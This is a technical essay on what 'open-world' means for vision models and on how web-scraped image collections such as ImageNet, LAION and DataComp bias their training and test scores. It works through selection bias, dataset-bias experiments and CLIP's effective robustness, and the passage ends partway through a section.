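# Open-world or open-Internet: what web-scraped images do to vision models and their tests

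## What "open-world" means and how image collections are made

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as what a photograph shows and where in the frame it appears. Most vision models today are neural networks, programs whose internal numbers a training procedure adjusts using a very large set of example images. Researchers now call many of these models "open-world", meaning roughly that they can name things outside any list fixed in advance. But the example images and the images in the standard tests come mostly from the public Internet, so critics say the models are open to the Internet and not to the world. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what researchers first meant by "open-world" and on how the image collections are made.

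### Fixed lists, open sets and open worlds

The basic task is image classification. An engineer fixes a list of categories, gathers labelled photographs of each, and trains a model to give any new photograph one category from the list. In the ImageNet Challenge, an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017, the list had 1,000 categories and each photograph had one correct label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Such a test is closed, meaning that every category in it also appeared in training. The model cannot answer "none of these", so if a photograph shows something off the list, it returns whichever listed category scores highest.

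The first formal account of the alternative came in 2013 from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. Their illustration is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds by drawing a boundary between them. Everything on the dog side of the boundary counts as a dog, however little it resembles any dog in the training photographs, and so a raccoon comes out as a dog. Open-set recognition is classification in which the system must also notice inputs that belong to none of its known categories. "Unknown" must always be a possible answer. To make this precise, Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training examples "open space", and define the risk of a recognition function f as a ratio:

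open space risk of f = (volume of open space that f labels as the category) ÷ (volume of everything that f labels as the category)

A good open-set system keeps the sum of this risk and its ordinary training error low, with a constant to set the balance between them. They also proposed a measure of how open a given problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories ÷ (testing categories + target categories))

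The target categories are the ones the system has to identify. Openness is zero when the numbers of training, testing and target categories are equal. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) pointed out that the formula can fall below zero, for example with 10 training, 15 testing and 3 target categories, and replaced the number of target categories with the number of training categories. Both versions use only the numbers of categories, so openness doesn't depend on where the images come from.

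Open-set recognition systems label an input "unknown" if it fits no known category, but do nothing more with it. Bendale and Boult (2014) gave the original definition of open-world recognition in *Towards Open World Recognition*. It requires a system to detect unknown inputs, which someone must then label (ideally a machine would, but Bendale and Boult assume a human). The system must then add the new categories without retraining from scratch, and keep detecting inputs that fit none of its categories. By this definition, a model that stops learning when it is released is not open-world, however many things it can name.

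Their own method represents each known category by the average of its training images in a space of visual features, and rejects a new image as unknown if it lies too far from every average. Adding a category then means computing one more average. For "the world", they used the 2010 ImageNet competition data, with its 1.2 million training images, and split the 1,000 test categories into 500 that the system could learn and 500 that served as unknowns. In the largest experiment, which was about 18% open by the openness formula, the method did almost 74% better than the version that could not reject anything. It was a fair test of openness to new categories, but the photographs of "unknown" things had come through the same search engines and human checks as the photographs of known ones.

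### CLIP, zero-shot classification and open vocabularies

Another way around the fixed list is to use language. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI first released in 2021, learned to match web images with their captions. Models like CLIP that learn from images and text together are called vision-language models. CLIP has two neural networks. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. The vectors lie in one shared space, and the angle between a picture's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well the two match.

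Training proceeds in batches of image–caption pairs. For each image i in the batch, the procedure computes the similarity s(i, j) to every caption j, and adjusts both encoders so as to raise

exp(s(i, i)/t) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/t),

which is the share of the total that goes to the image's own caption. It does the same for each caption against all the images. The number t, which training also sets, controls how sharply the nearest match stands out from the rest. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, the training set held 400 million pairs, which OpenAI found on the web with the help of 500,000 search queries.

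Classification then needs no further training. The user writes a short caption for each category ("a photo of a stove", "a photo of a sink"), runs the captions through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder, and picks the caption whose encoding is nearest to the picture's. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's public announcement of the model, the user only needs to supply the category names for any classification test. This procedure reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best earlier result without further training was 11.5%.

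This is zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories for which the model received no labelled training examples. The term "zero-shot" also has an older, stricter meaning. In the zero-shot learning that Geng and colleagues describe, the training images include none of the test categories, and the system has only side information about them, such as a list of attributes (a zebra is like a horse, with stripes). The CLIP paper uses the term more broadly, for performance on a test whose own training set the model never used. CLIP may well have trained on thousands of captioned images of zebras, so readers will misinterpret its scores if they take "zero-shot" to mean that the model has never encountered the category.

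"Open-vocabulary" is a more accurate term than "open-world". It describes a system that can take any word or phrase as a category, without a list fixed in training. *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from strict zero-shot learning because an open-vocabulary system may learn from captions, directly or through a model like CLIP, and those captions may contain the names of the supposedly new categories.

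*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) found that an open vocabulary does not give a model open-set recognition. The vocabulary is open in the sense that the user can choose any list of captions, but the list must be finite, and one caption will always be nearest to the picture. A picture of something missing from the list therefore still gets a name from it, which is the raccoon problem again. The vision-language models tested in the paper made this mistake often, and adding more captions worsened both their ordinary accuracy and their handling of unknowns.

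Some recent papers use "open-world" more loosely than Bendale and Boult defined it. Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025), in *Towards Open World Detection*, propose it as an umbrella term for tasks ranging from separating foreground from background to zero-shot detection. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, use it for free-form naming. They ask a chatbot-style model what a photograph shows, without giving it a list, and then convert the reply into the ImageNet category name closest to it in a text encoder's embedding space. On 625 ImageNet categories with their original labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.9% this way, against 75.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 names. The open model Qwen3-VL did better without the list, scoring 68.7% against 63.9% with it. These comparisons are useful, but the "open-world" score is still measured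 on a closed list of categories, and the system neither flags unknowns nor learns anything new, so it meets none of the three parts of Bendale and Boult's definition.

### How ImageNet was made

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and contains about 80,000 noun concepts. The team wanted 500 to 1,000 good photographs for each concept and searched for them on image search engines, which were Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr according to a 2009 ImageNet poster. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so the team collected over 10,000 candidates per concept on average. To get past the engines' limits on the number of results, they lengthened the queries ("whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

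In the retrospective essay *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022), the first of whom led the ImageNet project, recall that the top search results for a dog breed were cleanly centred portraits. The team therefore searched for phrases like "German shepherd in the kitchen", which widened the range of pictures, but only within what people had already put online. About a fifth of the concepts in the 2009 release had very few images, sometimes because the concept is hard to picture ("two-year-old horse") and sometimes because few pictures of it were online ("vespertilian bat").

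The project then hired about 50,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2009 to check the candidates through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and harder concepts required more votes, so "Burmese cat" needed more than "cat". Independent checkers found 99.7% of the labels correct in a sample of 80 concepts. But according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the workers saw no alternative labels, so they had little reason to reject a similar object that could plausibly pass for the target.

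By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most people who cite "ImageNet" mean a smaller benchmark that grew out of this database, the 1,000-category competition. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes the two. A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed test data and an agreed way of scoring, which lets different groups compare their models. Li and Krishna write that this benchmark's test images came from ImageNet; Russakovsky and colleagues, who describe the competition in more detail, write that the organisers collected new ones by ImageNet's methods. The difference matters little here, because on either account the training and test photographs came from the same kind of search. The competition ended in 2017, but Kisel and colleagues still call ImageNet the de facto standard for evaluating visual recognition.

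### How LAION and DataComp were made

People cannot check billions of images by hand, so the larger web-crawled collections use software instead. These collections consist of images gathered automatically from public web pages, usually paired with captions. The best-known public example is LAION-5B, which Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues presented in *LAION-5B* in 2022. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2008; a recent monthly snapshot covered about 3 billion pages. They extracted every image that had alt text, the description a web author can attach to an image for screen readers and search engines. They discarded pairs if the text was shorter than five characters or the image was smaller than five kilobytes.

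They then ran each image and its text through one of OpenAI's CLIP models (a multilingual version for text in other languages) and removed the pair if the similarity fell below 0.28 for English or 0.26 for anything else. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion were in English, 2.26 billion were in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text whose language the software could not identify. The standard for a matching picture and caption therefore came from an earlier model that was itself trained on web images.

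In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a contest in building collections. Competitors choose the data, everyone uses the same training code, and the resulting models are scored on 38 tests. The team built a pool of data for the contest, CommonPool, from Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022. The snapshots contained about 88 billion image addresses paired with alt text. The team tried to download some 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Filtering out obscene or otherwise unsafe material left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random. They also blurred faces. They published only a table of addresses and texts, without the images, so anyone who wants to use the collection must scrape the web again, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out.

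For training, Gadre and colleagues recommend DataComp-1B, a subset of CommonPool containing the 1.4 billion pairs that pass two further filters. One keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The other sorts the images into 100,000 groups by visual likeness and keeps only the groups that are nearest to at least one ImageNet training photograph. A CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2% on ImageNet, against 72.3% for one trained on the whole pool, and its average over the 38 tests rose from 62.1% to 66.3%. But the second filter also means that the images were chosen partly for their resemblance to ImageNet, an older web collection that also supplies the standard test.

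### Populations, samples and shifts

Suppose someone wants to know how well a model recognises kitchen stoves. The target population is the full set of views that the test score should be informative about, such as every stove in use in Kenya, seen from where the cook stands. The inclusion probability is the chance that a given member of that population ends up in the collection. A survey office that draws households at random from a complete register knows this chance for each household, but nobody knows it for a web-crawled collection. Before any filter is applied, someone has to have photographed the stove and put the picture on a public page with some text beside it, and the crawler has to have reached that page. A stove that nobody has photographed therefore has zero chance of being included. Schuhmann and colleagues can state their filter's cut-off to two decimal places, but there is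 no such figure for the earlier steps.

Random sampling at a late stage does not fix this. In the final draw for CommonPool, every pair had a known inclusion probability of about 98%, but the pairs were drawn from the 13.1 billion that had survived the filters, a population of web images rather than stoves.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested or used on. For example, a model trained on centred portraits of dogs may have to find dogs in security camera footage. The CLIP paper notes that a dataset tests a task on one particular distribution of images, so a high score on ImageNet measures performance on photographs like ImageNet's. How well the model does on other kinds of images has to be tested separately.

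Researchers who accept these facts still draw different conclusions from them. Some hold that web-trained models are open only to the Internet, because views that nobody photographs and posts cannot appear in the training images or the tests. Others hold that the web is broad enough, and that models trained on billions of varied pictures generalize to other kinds of images. Still others hold that no collection can represent "the world" until someone defines what that term covers.

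## The case that web-trained models are open only to the Internet

### Telling collections apart

If every large image collection were a fair sample of what people see, nobody could tell which collection a photograph came from. Torralba and Efros tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) with a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier to name an image's collection, using 1,000 random images from each of 12 well-known collections, and tested it on 300 other images from each. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

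Some of this is to be expected, since one collection may concentrate on cities and another on countryside. So the researchers repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars most recognisable as coming from Caltech-101 were side views, and those from ImageNet were racing cars.

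Torralba and Efros then trained car classifiers on six collections and tested each one on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. It averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection, and 27.5% when they didn't. There were exceptions, such as a classifier for people that did better on the other collections than on ImageNet, where it had trained, because two of the others were very easy. They found the general drop surprising because most of the collections came from the Internet. Part of their explanation was that keyword searches return only particular types of image, so collecting from the Internet doesn't guarantee a fair sample.

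Networks can also tell much larger collections apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the 2011 game with three of them: YFCC, which holds 100 million Flickr images, CC, which holds 12 million images with text from the wider Internet, and DataComp. A neural network trained on a million images from each named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, where guessing gives 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. File compression does not explain the result, because the network still scored 68.4% after Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. As expected, the network did no better than chance on new images when the three collections were random samples from YFCC.

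The network's 84.7% accuracy shows that all three collections differ from one another, so at most one of them can be a fair sample of the visual world. If two were random samples of the same population, no classifier could tell those two apart. The best possible score would then be 66.7%, from correctly labeling every image in the third collection and half of the rest.

The game can't establish how far any collection is from the visual world, or whether the differences between collections matter for recognising things. The volunteers mentioned white backgrounds and products as signs of DataComp, and people and scenery as signs of YFCC, but Liu and He write that the concrete forms the bias takes are still largely unclear. Torralba and Efros had already explained that a collection's bias is hard to measure directly because the collection would have to be compared with the real visual world,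 which would itself have to take the form of a collection, possibly a biased one. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), they and Khosla, Zhou and colleagues tried to split what a model learns into "visual world" weights common to all collections and a separate bias for each. But if all the collections share a bias because they all come from the web, that bias ends up in the common weights and is mistaken for part of the visual world.

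### From a view to a test image

A critic of web-trained models can avoid this difficulty by reasoning from how the images are gathered. Take a view x, such as a greasy stove at night, seen from where the cook stands. Its inclusion probability is the product of six numbers, one for each step on the way into a test:

s(x) = P(photographed) × P(uploaded) × P(captioned) × P(crawled) × P(kept by the filter) × P(picked for the benchmark),

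where each probability assumes that the view has passed the steps before it. A training image goes through the first five.

The first losses occur when the photograph is taken. According to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), an article about the purpose-made test set ObjectNet, researchers usually take images from existing repositories such as Flickr, whose photographers weren't thinking of AI training. Torralba and Efros call the resulting slant capture bias. In their example, almost all the mugs in a Google image search for "mug" had the handle on the right.

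Uploading also skews the collection, because some people upload far more than others. One street photographer accounts for 200,000 images in YFCC, according to Flickr Foundation's *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 2*. That is about one image in every 500. LAION-5B and DataComp both required alt text, which excluded pictures that nobody had described. A photo captioned "our new place" can still bring a stove into the collection without the word "stove". Pages also disappear, and DataComp's makers obtained fewer than half of the images they tried to download.

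The filter matters most to the critic's case. LAION's software discarded an image and its text when CLIP found too little similarity between them. Sometimes the caption was wrong, but sometimes CLIP had failed to recognise what was in the picture. A view that CLIP handles badly was therefore less likely to be included. This is selection bias in the strict sense, because inclusion depends on the quantity that a later test is supposed to measure.

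An experiment supports the last step. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) asked what ImageNet would have looked like if its makers had chosen images by caption alone. They searched an earlier LAION release of 400 million image-caption pairs for captions containing the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and kept an image if its caption was also close enough in meaning to the category's definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 categories. Its images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the categories, and models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet.

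Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to whether images were selected by looking at them or by caption alone. ImageNet's workers looked at each picture, so they could reject any that looked odd, and the images that remained were stereotypical. If images are selected by caption alone, those with the same caption are equally likely to be selected however they look. In later test sets made by ImageNet's method, Shirali and Hardt found that images fewer workers had approved were closer to LAIONet, which supports their explanation.

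The comparison between ImageNet and LAIONet is limited because LAION had already dropped image-text pairs with low CLIP similarity scores, so the images did influence selection at an earlier step. CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only about 2%. Someone who thinks the web is broad enough can take this as evidence that training on broader data nearly eliminates the accuracy gap. A critic would expect a small difference anyway, because ImageNet and LAIONet share every earlier step of the chain with CLIP's own training images.

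Modest preferences along the chain compound into a large one. If attractive, well-lit views are 44% more likely than ordinary ones to pass each of the six steps, they end up about nine times as likely to be included (1.44⁶ ≈ 9).

### What selection does to a test score

Let q be the target population and e(x) the model's error on view x, meaning the chance that it gets x wrong. The figure one would like to know is the average error over the whole population, written E_q[e]. But a web test set contains each view in proportion to q(x) × s(x), so the average error on it is

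error on web images = E_q[s × e] ÷ E_q[s].

The covariance of s and e measures whether they rise and fall together. By definition, Cov_q(s, e) = E_q[s × e] − E_q[s] × E_q[e]. Substituting this into the line above gives

error on web images = E_q[e] + Cov_q(s, e) ÷ E_q[s].

The last term is the selection bias. It is zero if every view has the same chance of inclusion, or if the model does equally well on all of them. If the covariance is negative, meaning the model makes fewer mistakes on the views most likely to reach the web, the measured error is too low.

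Suppose that 20% of views are photogenic and 80% are ordinary, and that the photogenic ones are nine times as likely to be included.

| | Photogenic views | Ordinary views |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target population | 20% | 80% |
| Inclusion probability s | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Model's error e | 5% | 40% |
| Share of the web test set | 69.2% | 30.8% |

The true error is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%. The average inclusion probability is 0.2 × 0.009 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0026, and the covariance between inclusion probability and error is −0.000448. Dividing the covariance by the average inclusion probability gives −17.2 percentage points, so the error measured on web images is 15.8%, less than half the true error.

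We can expect the covariance to be negative because the training images came through the same chain. Training lowers the average error over the training set, where a photogenic view also counts nine times as much as an ordinary one. Wherever the model can improve on one kind only at the expense of the other, training favours the photogenic kind. Even without such a conflict, the model has far more examples of photogenic views to learn from. *LAION-C*, a 2025 paper on robustness tests, gives an example. Blur and compression damage used to be hard for models trained on ImageNet, but web-scraped training sets are full of both, and recent models' scores on the older tests are levelling off near the top.

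Liu and He's other main experiment fits this account. They trained models without labels on each of six collections and measured each model's loss (a score where lower is better) on all six. On every collection, the model trained on that collection did best. Loss also rose less on collections from the same source. A model trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.772 on DataComp and 1.801 on LAION, which also comes from Common Crawl, but 2.216 on the Flickr images of YFCC. Mixing sources does help, since a model trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the best average loss.

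The covariance tends to be negative, but Shirali and Hardt found an exception. When they weighted LAIONet's categories by how often each occurs there, instead of equally, the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models fell by another 5 to 10 points. Those models did worse on the more common categories, so the covariance of frequency and error across categories was positive. ImageNet has about the same number of training images per category, so its models didn't get the extra training on common things that a web crawl would provide. The critic's argument therefore applies best to a model trained on a crawl and tested on images from the same crawl. Even then, calculating a number from the formula requires measuring e(x) on the views that rarely reach the web.

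### Why more images of the same kind do not help

A larger test makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias, which does not depend on the number of images. In the invented example, a test with 10,000 web images would put the error between about 15.1% and 16.5%, with 95% confidence. A million images would narrow the range to between 15.7% and 15.8%, but the true error would still be 33%.

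Survey statisticians know this problem well. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an identity for the gap between a sample's average and the population's, and applies it to surveys about the 2016 US presidential election. Because one side's voters were slightly less likely to answer, a sample of some two million people was no more informative than a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

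Another response is to weight each image in proportion to 1 ÷ s(x). The ordinary views then regain their proper share, and the example comes out at exactly 33%. Survey researchers routinely do this when they know the sampling probabilities, but for a web crawl the weights would have to be guesses.

Even perfect knowledge of s(x) would not be enough, because some views have no chance of inclusion. Suppose that one view in ten never reaches the web, and that the other nine-tenths divide as before. The test has no images of the missing tenth to weight, so the corrected test still gives an error of 33%. If the model gets every missing view right, its true error is 29.7%, and if it gets every one wrong, 39.7%. No quantity of web images can narrow that range. The only ways to narrow it are to collect some of the missing views or to argue that they resemble the ones that got online.

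The weak point of the argument is that someone has to choose the target population q. Torralba and Efros concede that it makes little sense to speak of an unbiased representation of the visual world without naming the observer and the task, since a bird and a human see different things. If the task is to sort pictures that people post online, q is the population of web images, and the bias largely disappears. The critic's complaint is about systems meant for kitchens and streets, whose makers report scores from web photographs.

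### Openness of labels, of recognition and of image source

People may call a model "open-world" because it can answer in any words (openness of labels), because it notices when it faces something outside its categories (openness to unknown objects), or because its images come from anywhere it might be used (openness of image source). A model can have any one of these kinds of openness without the other two.

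Conti and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, studied openness of labels. They showed 13 models images from ten existing datasets and asked "What type of object is in this image?" without giving a list of answers. They note that Bendale and Boult used "open world" in a different sense, and that they themselves use it to mean only that the answers are unconstrained.

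Free-form answers are hard to mark, since a model may write "sofa" where the label is "couch". One of the four measures checks whether the label appears word for word in the reply, while another has a language model judge whether the reply fits the label. Qwen2VL 7B, the best of the 13 models by the language model's marking, averaged 60.3% on that measure and 22.9% by exact words. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that was given the list of categories, averaged 76.5%. On the datasets of car and aircraft models, one system scored 0.0% by exact words and 76.7% by the language model's marking, evidently because a reply can be correct but generic, such as "dog" for a pug. When the question named the subject ("What type of flower is in this image?"), an average of 12.5% of the generic replies became specific. On a subset of the datasets, the newer Qwen2.5VL 7B scored 71.5% by the language model's marking,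 against 62.2% for Qwen2VL 7B.

The paper does not give the origin of the images, except that EuroSAT consists of satellite pictures. According to Torralba and Efros, a team gathered Caltech-101 with Google and cleaned it by hand, and the SUN scene images also came from the Internet. So at least two of the ten "open-world" tests use web photographs, and at least one, EuroSAT, doesn't. Given the list of categories, CLIP scored 87.1% on Caltech-101's 100 categories and only 42.7% on EuroSAT's ten. The critic would predict this gap, but CLIP scored only 27.2% on photographs of 100 aircraft models, so the difficulty of the categories could explain the low EuroSAT score just as well.

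The main evidence on unknown objects comes from Miller and colleagues, who set out to refute the idea that Internet-scale training makes a model open-set by default. They count an object as unknown if its name is missing from the user's list of captions, however often such objects appeared in the training data. Older research counted an object as unknown if it was missing from the training set.

Their test uses each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice. The first time, the model chooses from a list of all 1,000 category names. The second time, they delete the correct name, so any answer from the list is wrong and the model should show low confidence. They then looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the right answers from the first round and reject the wrong ones from the second. For the six classifiers they tested, when the threshold kept 95% of the right answers, only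 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were right. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers right rejected nearly 90% or more of the right answers.

They also added nonsense words to the list as decoys, so that a strange object might match one of those instead. With 2,500 decoys, one model, ImageBind, went from 50,000 errors to 22,872, but its ordinary accuracy also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%.

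This result is sometimes useful to the critic, but it isn't evidence about the Internet. A model trained on a perfect random sample of the world's views would fail in the same way if it had to choose from a finite list. Miller and colleagues ran the classification test on ImageNet, so their images of unknown objects also came from the web.

The source of the images can still affect how well a model rejects images that don't show its target. Torralba and Efros trained car detectors on six collections and tested each one against "not car" images, first from its own collection and then from all six. For three of the collections the score fell by 16% to 20%, because the detectors mistook unfamiliar backgrounds and objects for cars. The detector trained on ImageNet did not get worse, even though ImageNet's images came from the web. Torralba and Efros credit the large variety of its "not car" images.

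The complaint that models are open to the Internet and not to the world is about where their training images come from. No published paper appears to make it in those words. Torralba and Efros come close when they write that datasets, instead of helping to train models for "the real open world", have become closed worlds of their own. Li, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Internet Explorer*, call the datasets behind general-purpose vision models "tiny, out-of-date snapshots of the Internet". But their remedy is to let a model search the Internet for more training images, so they don't object to the Internet as a source.

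Newer tests have expanded the range of labels much faster than the range of image sources. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) presents OODConceptBench, a benchmark for open-world concept recognition that includes recent inventions, fictional things, cultural blind spots and unusual viewpoints. Its initial pool of 47,747 images came from web search, supplemented by an image generator for concepts that were hard to find online. This is a sensible way to get pictures of rare things, but a generated picture is no substitute for a view of the thing itself, because the generator had to be trained on existing images.

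Some researchers who rely on web data accept much of this argument. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which is about models that predict how physical surroundings change, assumes that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalize. It adds that only the open Internet currently scales to the diversity required, so developers must extract as much physical understanding as they can from the data they have. A critic can accept all this and still ask how models will handle views that never got online. That depends on how much a model can work out about a greasy stove at night from photographs of other stoves, greasy surfaces and dark rooms.

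## The case that the web is broad enough

Defenders of web data answer that a model can generalize to many views missing from its training images if those images are varied enough. Researchers can check this by testing models on images collected differently from the training images and measuring how much their accuracy drops.

### Effective robustness

Accuracy usually falls on such images, but the size of the fall can be a misleading measure of robustness, as *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) explains. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B loses 14 points and A loses only 5, even though B is more accurate on both tests.

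To compare the two fairly, one has to know what shifted score to expect from a model with a given standard score. Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 models that had trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. They plotted each model's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set, and the points fell close to a line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a later remake of the ImageNet test set, and nearly as good for the purpose-made set ObjectNet. They fitted the line to log-odds, ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which keeps its predictions between 0% and 100%. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x, then

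effective robustness of f = (shifted accuracy of f) − β(standard accuracy of f).

If the line predicts 68% for a model with A's standard accuracy and 80% for one with B's, then A's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points and B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) recommends this measure for comparing sources of training data because it removes the effects of training settings and the number of images.

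Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, which are test sets of unmodified images rather than images that researchers have blurred or otherwise altered. Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. A model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection was 0.23 points below it. So in 2020 the defenders had only a small trend in their favour, and Taori and colleagues expected that closing the gap would take new algorithms.

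### CLIP rises above the line

CLIP changed this in 2021. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). The line predicts 63% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would get 69%, an effective robustness of 6 points. People do about equally well on the two sets, so half of the gap remained. CLIP did even better on some other sets, and OpenAI announced that CLIP had closed up to 75% of the gap.

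OpenAI's explanation was that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who studies only past exam papers. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's training set, so its score should be a better guide to performance elsewhere. To test this, OpenAI used ImageNet's training images to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve, so the gain came from familiarity with ImageNet.

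A defender can accept most of the critic's argument on this evidence. Models do become closed to whatever lies outside their training images, and ImageNet was a narrow collection. But the remedy is a wider collection, which the web supplied. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that CLIP models from OpenCLIP, a public project that trains them, were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. They kept part of this advantage after further training on ImageNet.

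CLIP may sit above the line partly because the line predicts accuracy on shifted test sets from ImageNet accuracy, which is higher for models trained on ImageNet. A model trained on other data scores lower on ImageNet than its general ability would suggest, so it looks robust even when its shifted accuracy is normal for that ability. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) replaces the line with a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from accuracy on several ordinary test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models. The plane usually predicted CLIP's shifted accuracy better than ImageNet accuracy alone did, so less of CLIP's performance needs to be attributed to robustness.

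The advantage was also confined to natural shifts. On the other kinds of shift in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models. This matters less for the present dispute, because those shifts involve altered image files, while a picture of a greasy stove is unaltered.

### Varied images or language?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its robustness might have had nothing to do with the breadth of the web. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, language in training, written prompts in testing, and the loss function.

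They used earlier work, including that of Taori and colleagues, to rule out the number of images as the explanation. Training on a random part of the same collection lowers a model's accuracy but leaves the model on the same line.

To test whether language makes models robust, they recovered from Flickr the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one model to match these images with their text, as CLIP does, and another to sort the same images into categories without any text. A benefit from language would have put the first model above the line, but both stayed close to it. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

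Then they did the reverse, keeping a varied set of images and removing nearly all the language. They used about 15 million images from YFCC, the Flickr collection, and started with a network trained on the pictures alone. For labels, they searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet categories, which gave them 1.7 million labelled images. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with their full text scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models scored poorly, but they were about equally far above the line.

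The prompts turned out to be a false lead. In over a hundred experiments, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect, because guesses are just as accurate after the images change. Suppose a model on the line, with 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, guesses at random on half of the images. Its scores drop to about 37.6% and 31.6%. If the line lowers the log-odds by the same amount everywhere, it predicts only 25.4% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 37.6% on ImageNet, so guessing has added 6 points of effective robustness, as much as CLIP has. For this reason Taori and colleagues also look at relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images, which in this example is a loss of about 31 points.

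Finally, models trained on ImageNet with loss functions like CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. The kind of training images was the remaining explanation, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more varied images.

The experiments give convincing evidence about what did not cause the robustness. The evidence about variety is less direct, because Fang and colleagues inferred its effect by comparing collections and did not vary it separately. The captioned ImageNet images and the YFCC images all came from Flickr, but ImageNet's workers had to approve each picture, while the YFCC subset included any image with an English title or description. So a model can gain effective robustness from a less selective sample of the same website, which agrees with what Shirali and Hardt found when they chose images by caption alone. Defenders can fairly say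 that much of the harm came from ImageNet's makers and not from the web. The experiments don't test the earlier steps, in which people decide what to photograph and post.

CLIP's robustness to different image styles seems to come more from training on those particular styles than from a general ability to handle new ones. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) changed which styles were in CLIP's training set, and effective robustness changed on sketches and artistic renditions but hardly at all on natural photographs.

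### A lopsided web

A large crawl can be varied and still very uneven. Among the YFCC images that Fang and colleagues labelled, the most common category had 280,351 images and the rarest had one. This unevenness should make scores on web images too high, according to the critic's formula.

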